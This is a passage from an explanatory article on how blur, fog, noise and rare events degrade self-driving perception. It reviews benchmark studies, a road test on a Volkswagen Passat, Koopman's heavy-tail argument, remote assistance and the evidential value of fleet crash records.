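The detectors in the 2018 experiment are now old, and newer ones might perform better with blur and haze. Even if they don't, a lower detection score may not lead to worse driving. A vehicle that handles every blurred test image can still encounter something that wasn't in the test images.

### Brittleness in newer systems

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, 2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to three standard collections of labelled photographs, each at five strengths. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds objects and falls when it makes false detections. On images of city streets, the widely used detector Faster R-CNN scored 36.4 on clean images and an average of 12.2 on corrupted ones, a third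 of its original performance. On simpler photographs it kept about 60% of its clean score.

The team then repainted the training photographs in the textures of randomly chosen paintings, so that the network would rely less on texture. Training on both the originals and the repainted copies raised the score on corrupted street images from 12.2 to 17.2 and left the clean score almost unchanged. In simulated fog with β = 0.02 per metre, the same density as in the earlier haze example, the detector kept 72% of its clean performance instead of 51%. Even with this training, the detector still lost more than half its performance on corrupted images of city streets.

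In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) tested 32 image changes on two newer kinds of system. SegFormer labels every pixel of an image as road, vehicle, tree and so on. DAVE-2 turns each camera image directly into steering and throttle commands, without a separate list of objects. Both ran on computer-generated scenes.

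SegFormer's score measured how much its labels overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell from 0.66 on unaltered images to about 0.2 under the strongest impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark pixels over the image. The driving results depended heavily on the simulator. When the images had false colours, DAVE-2 completed 24% of its runs in one simulator and 82% in the other.

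Retraining on altered images helped both systems in simulated weather. SegFormer's overlap rose from 0.365 to 0.520 in fog and from 0.385 to 0.650 in rain. DAVE-2's success rate in fog rose from 14% to 57%, but it still failed on 6 of the 15 test roads. It also wandered more within its lane than before on the clear-weather runs it completed. Part of the improvement may have come from the retraining scenes themselves, which were new to both systems. A fairer comparison would include a model retrained on the same scenes without the alterations.

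At the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, connected detection scores to braking. They ran five recent detectors on simulated video from a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h), in 972 combinations of weather, light and obstruction and then in 1,056 more, many of them harsher. The car's stopping distance in metres is

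s·r/3.6 + s²/(250f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. With a one-second reaction and dry asphalt (f = 0.75), the car travels about 13.4 metres before it brakes and 12.4 metres while braking. The study set its limit at 25.55 metres. To pass, the average score of the five detectors had to reach 0.75 before the car came that close to the sign.

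The detectors passed easily when the sign was in full view and the weather was clear, and in many other combinations of conditions. But when a parked ambulance hid part of the sign, still in clear weather, the average score was close to zero at 25.55 metres and reached 0.75 only within 13.55 metres, which would leave the car less than a tenth of a second to react. On a rainy night, the score rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 as the car got closer, and then recovered. Fog and low light hurt detection more than any other weather or lighting conditions.

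The team kept the dry-road limit even for rainy scenes, although by its own formula a car on wet asphalt may need about 51 metres to stop, so some of the rain results are too generous. In other respects the test may be too harsh, because the five detectors were trained on a general collection of photographs rather than a carmaker's driving data, and a human driver might also notice a half-hidden sign late. The study shows that recent off-the-shelf detectors remain brittle, but it doesn't measure the proprietary systems in robotaxis, which also use maps and other sensors.

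### From a worse image to a worse drive

All the detector tests so far used recorded or simulated video, in which the detector's output had no effect on the next image. On the road, a steering error moves the car, so the camera takes the next image from the wrong position. At 20 km/h, a car that points one degree off course drifts sideways by about 10 centimetres a second. If the error persists, the car is a metre out of position after ten seconds, but if it alternates between left and right, the car stays roughly on course. The average squared error would be the same in both cases.

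In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) measured this gap with a Volkswagen Passat on a 450-metre public street with three curves, parked cars and no lane markings. They tested 72 alterations to camera images and the output of LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A version of DAVE-2 steered using the camera images. A separate system grouped the laser points into objects and planned a path around them.

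The team first applied each alteration to a recorded drive. It then replayed recordings on the car's computer to check that the alteration ran fast enough, within 33 milliseconds for an image and 200 for a laser scan. Finally, it altered the live sensor data while the car drove itself at 20 km/h. Adding fog to a camera image took 288 milliseconds on average, so the team left fog, one of the conditions of most interest here, out of the road tests of the camera system.

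The table compares some of the camera results. The offline error is the mean squared difference in steering between altered and unaltered images, at the alteration strength that made it largest.

| Change to the image | Offline error | Road test at highest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops | 1.88 | Completed |
| Stretched contrast (histogram equalisation) | 1.30 | Completed |
| JPEG compression | 0.73 | Steered too sharply |
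| Frosted-glass blur | 0.50 | Steered too sharply |
| Defocus blur | 0.39 | Completed |
| Gaussian blur | 0.37 | Completed |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | Collision near the end |

Across all the camera tests, the rank correlation between offline error and failure rate was 0.56, where 1 means the two rankings of the alterations were identical and 0 means they were unrelated. None of the five worst cases offline was among the five worst on the road. Offline testing gave a rough idea of which alterations were harmful but did not identify the most dangerous ones.

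The LiDAR system showed a weaker correlation (0.40) between lost detections and failure rate. Randomly removing laser points made it lose about a quarter of its detections offline, yet the car completed its route. Impulse noise made it lose less than 4%, but every road run failed. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw that, although average detection stayed high, parked cars briefly vanished and reappeared in the system's output during the drives, which probably kept the planner from settling on a path.

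The car's success with defocus and Gaussian blur is consistent with the 2018 results. DAVE-2 needs to find the edge of a drivable lane, which is large and near, while NREC's detectors had to find people. The driving test did not include anyone stepping into the road. The results show that a fall in a detector's score cannot be converted into a crash rate without testing the rest of the vehicle.

The same study provides the best evidence for retraining. The team retrained the camera model with altered copies of its original training images, then drove the original and retrained versions in five real conditions: clear weather, wet ground, sun glare, raindrops on the windscreen and mud on the windscreen. The retrained model completed all 15 runs, while the original completed only 4, three of them in clear weather. The altered images contained no new scenes, so new scenes can't explain the gain.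 However, the team trained and tested the model on the same street, with three runs per condition, so the result may not carry over to an unfamiliar road.

### How much alteration is fair

Almost any detector will fail if a tester blurs the picture enough. In the 2025 simulator study, the researchers set the maximum strength of each alteration just below the point where they themselves could no longer understand the scene. A failure at that level may be forgivable, because a careful driver slows down when they can barely see, and a vehicle could do the same if it detected that its view was poor.

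The number of changed pixels is a bad guide to how much a fair test can alter an image. Michaelis and colleagues found that fog, which alters the whole image but leaves local shapes largely intact, often did less harm than impulse noise, which alters only a few pixels.

Hu, Salay and colleagues, in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, proposed basing the limit on what people can see. For each kind of change, testers would find the range over which human perception stays the same and require the software to be equally steady over that range. If a change is invisible to people, the software should not react to it. If it is visible but leaves the object recognisable, the testers must justify the requirement for that kind of change separately. Some outputs should change with the image, such as the position of the detector's box when the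 tester shifts a pedestrian to the left.

To demonstrate the method, the researchers added random noise to one street photograph. An algorithm that estimates what people can see rated the noise as invisible up to a variance of 0.067. But at a variance of 0.001, the detector YOLOv4 mislabelled a sign as a traffic light. It also found a car that it had missed in the original.

The upper limit looks too high. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, a variance of 0.067 changes a typical pixel by 0.26, about a quarter of the full range, which most people would see as heavy grain. A variance of 0.001 changes it by only 0.03, so the detector's mistake at that level still counts against it. But a safety requirement would need limits checked with human viewers on far more than one image.

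The method also works only for changes that testers can write as a formula. Hu and colleagues say they can't yet handle changes to a pedestrian's clothes, for example. An unfamiliar outfit could make a person as hard for a detector to recognise as haze does, even though people would recognise the person just as easily.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Blur and haze tests alter recorded scenes, so they cannot add a kind of object or event that the recordings lack. Applying 15 corruptions at five strengths to 10,000 pictures produces 750,000 altered images, but still only 10,000 scenes. If no scene contains a construction worker, no altered image will contain one either. The tests can expose weakly learned objects that appear in the recordings, perhaps including the yellow clothing described earlier.

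In his NASA slides, Koopman explains why the missing events could matter so much. If serious mishaps should happen no more than once in 100 million miles, testers would need to drive several times that distance to check, so he assumes a billion miles of testing. He also assumes the vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and compares two ways those surprises could arise.

If there are 100 equally common types of surprise, each occurs once per 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, engineers would see each type about ten times, with less than a 1% chance of missing any of them. With luck, they would then fix them all.

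If there are 100,000 types, each occurs once per 100 billion miles. The test still produces about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are of different types, so the engineers see only about 1% of them. After they fix those, 99% of the risk remains, and the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Halving the risk would require finding and fixing half the types, which would take about 69 billion miles.

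This second case is called a heavy tail, where there are so many kinds of rare event that together they account for much of the risk. In a 2018 blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman concluded that test-driving a vehicle and fixing each failure might never make it acceptably safe. He argued that the vehicle would also need to detect when it had encountered something unexpected and stay safe while uncertain.

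The arithmetic is sound, but nobody knows how heavy the real tail is, and the slides put a question mark after the term. Real surprises also vary in frequency, so early fixes should remove the common ones and help more than the second case suggests. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that each fix removes only the type of surprise the engineers saw. If each fix also removed nine related types, the same billion miles would remove nearly 10% of the risk, and the distance between surprises would rise to about 1.1 million miles. Much of the disagreement between Koopman and developers is about how widely a trained network generalizes from one example.

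### Retraining and remote assistance

In his 2026 essay, Koopman defines an edge case as anything the training data lacks, even if it is common. Ordinary things can also combine into an edge case. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A training set can contain many people, poles and stop signs and still lack this distinction.

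Koopman argues that such combinations are practically infinite, so developers will never catch them all. They need to catch enough to make the remaining risk acceptable, which he thinks is "easily a decade away", if it is possible. His argument rests partly on his definition of an edge case as any mistake without an equipment fault, which means there will be edge cases as long as there are mistakes. Only driving data can show how often they cause harm.

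Koopman also warns that retraining may fail even for a known problem. He cites a March 2026 Wired report that a school district tried and failed to help Waymo, the robotaxi company, train its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning, in which one network handles everything from images to driving commands, may be the cause, because engineers may struggle to work out which new examples will remove an unwanted behavior. A single case cannot show how often retraining fails.

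The example differs from the successful retraining on the Passat because near a school bus, a small change in the picture can reverse the correct response. A car must stay stopped while the bus's stop sign is extended but may ignore the sign once it folds back. Training on blurred or muddy images teaches a network that the correct response stays the same when the picture changes, so a network could become very steady under blur and still respond incorrectly to the bus.

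Robotaxi companies cover part of the gap with remote assistants, people who advise a car when it is uncertain. Koopman doesn't object to this, but he considers it safety-critical work and doubts that robotaxis are viable for general use without it. For it to succeed, the car must detect when it needs help, and the assistant must understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve the problem, and avoid mistakes that the car can't correct. If an assistant wrongly reports that a red light is green, the car may drive through it.

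Detection failures can also prevent a car from requesting remote help, since a detector that misses a pedestrian may not trigger a call. Koopman estimates that a remote assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complex situation, and a car at 30 mph covers about 130 metres in ten. Remote help therefore suits a car that has stopped because it can't interpret a situation far better than one about to hit somebody. A power cut could also cause many cars to request help at once.

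### The case for fleet records

Developers accept much of the problem. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. The driver-assistance supplier Mobileye concedes that collecting more data brings diminishing returns. Its *Diagnosing the Long Tail* instead describes software that finds the most important failures, identifies why they matter and trains against them. This is a company's account of its own products, but the approach addresses the weak assumption in Koopman's arithmetic, because fixing the cause of a failure may also fix many related types. Simulation can then repeat dangerous situations cheaply and without risk, but Koopman objects in his slides that simulation, like a test track, covers only situations that somebody has thought of.

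The strongest reply is based on results from real driving. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) describes Jonathan Slotkin's New York Times argument about Waymo's record over roughly 100 million miles without a human driver. Slotkin compared the results to a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment clearly works.

This reply is strong because a crash rate includes every kind of surprise in proportion to how often it occurs, without anyone having to list the types first. If a fleet has few crashes over a long distance, the tail has caused little harm over that distance, whether it contains 100 types or 100,000. Unlike any image test, the record also covers the whole system, including the remote assistants.

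A fleet's driving record is much more informative about common crashes than about the rarest ones. If a fleet had a critical mishap once per 100 million miles on average, it would have a 37% chance of driving 100 million miles without one. This is consistent with CleanTechnica's headline, according to which billions of miles are needed before anyone trusts the trend.

Koopman (2025) adds, in a mailing-list post in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that human crash rates vary too much to give a firm baseline and that companies have an incentive to choose favourable data. He also notes that each software update or change in the surroundings could make earlier miles less relevant. Retraining a network to fix an edge case is one such update, so the improved system starts with a shorter record than the one it replaces.
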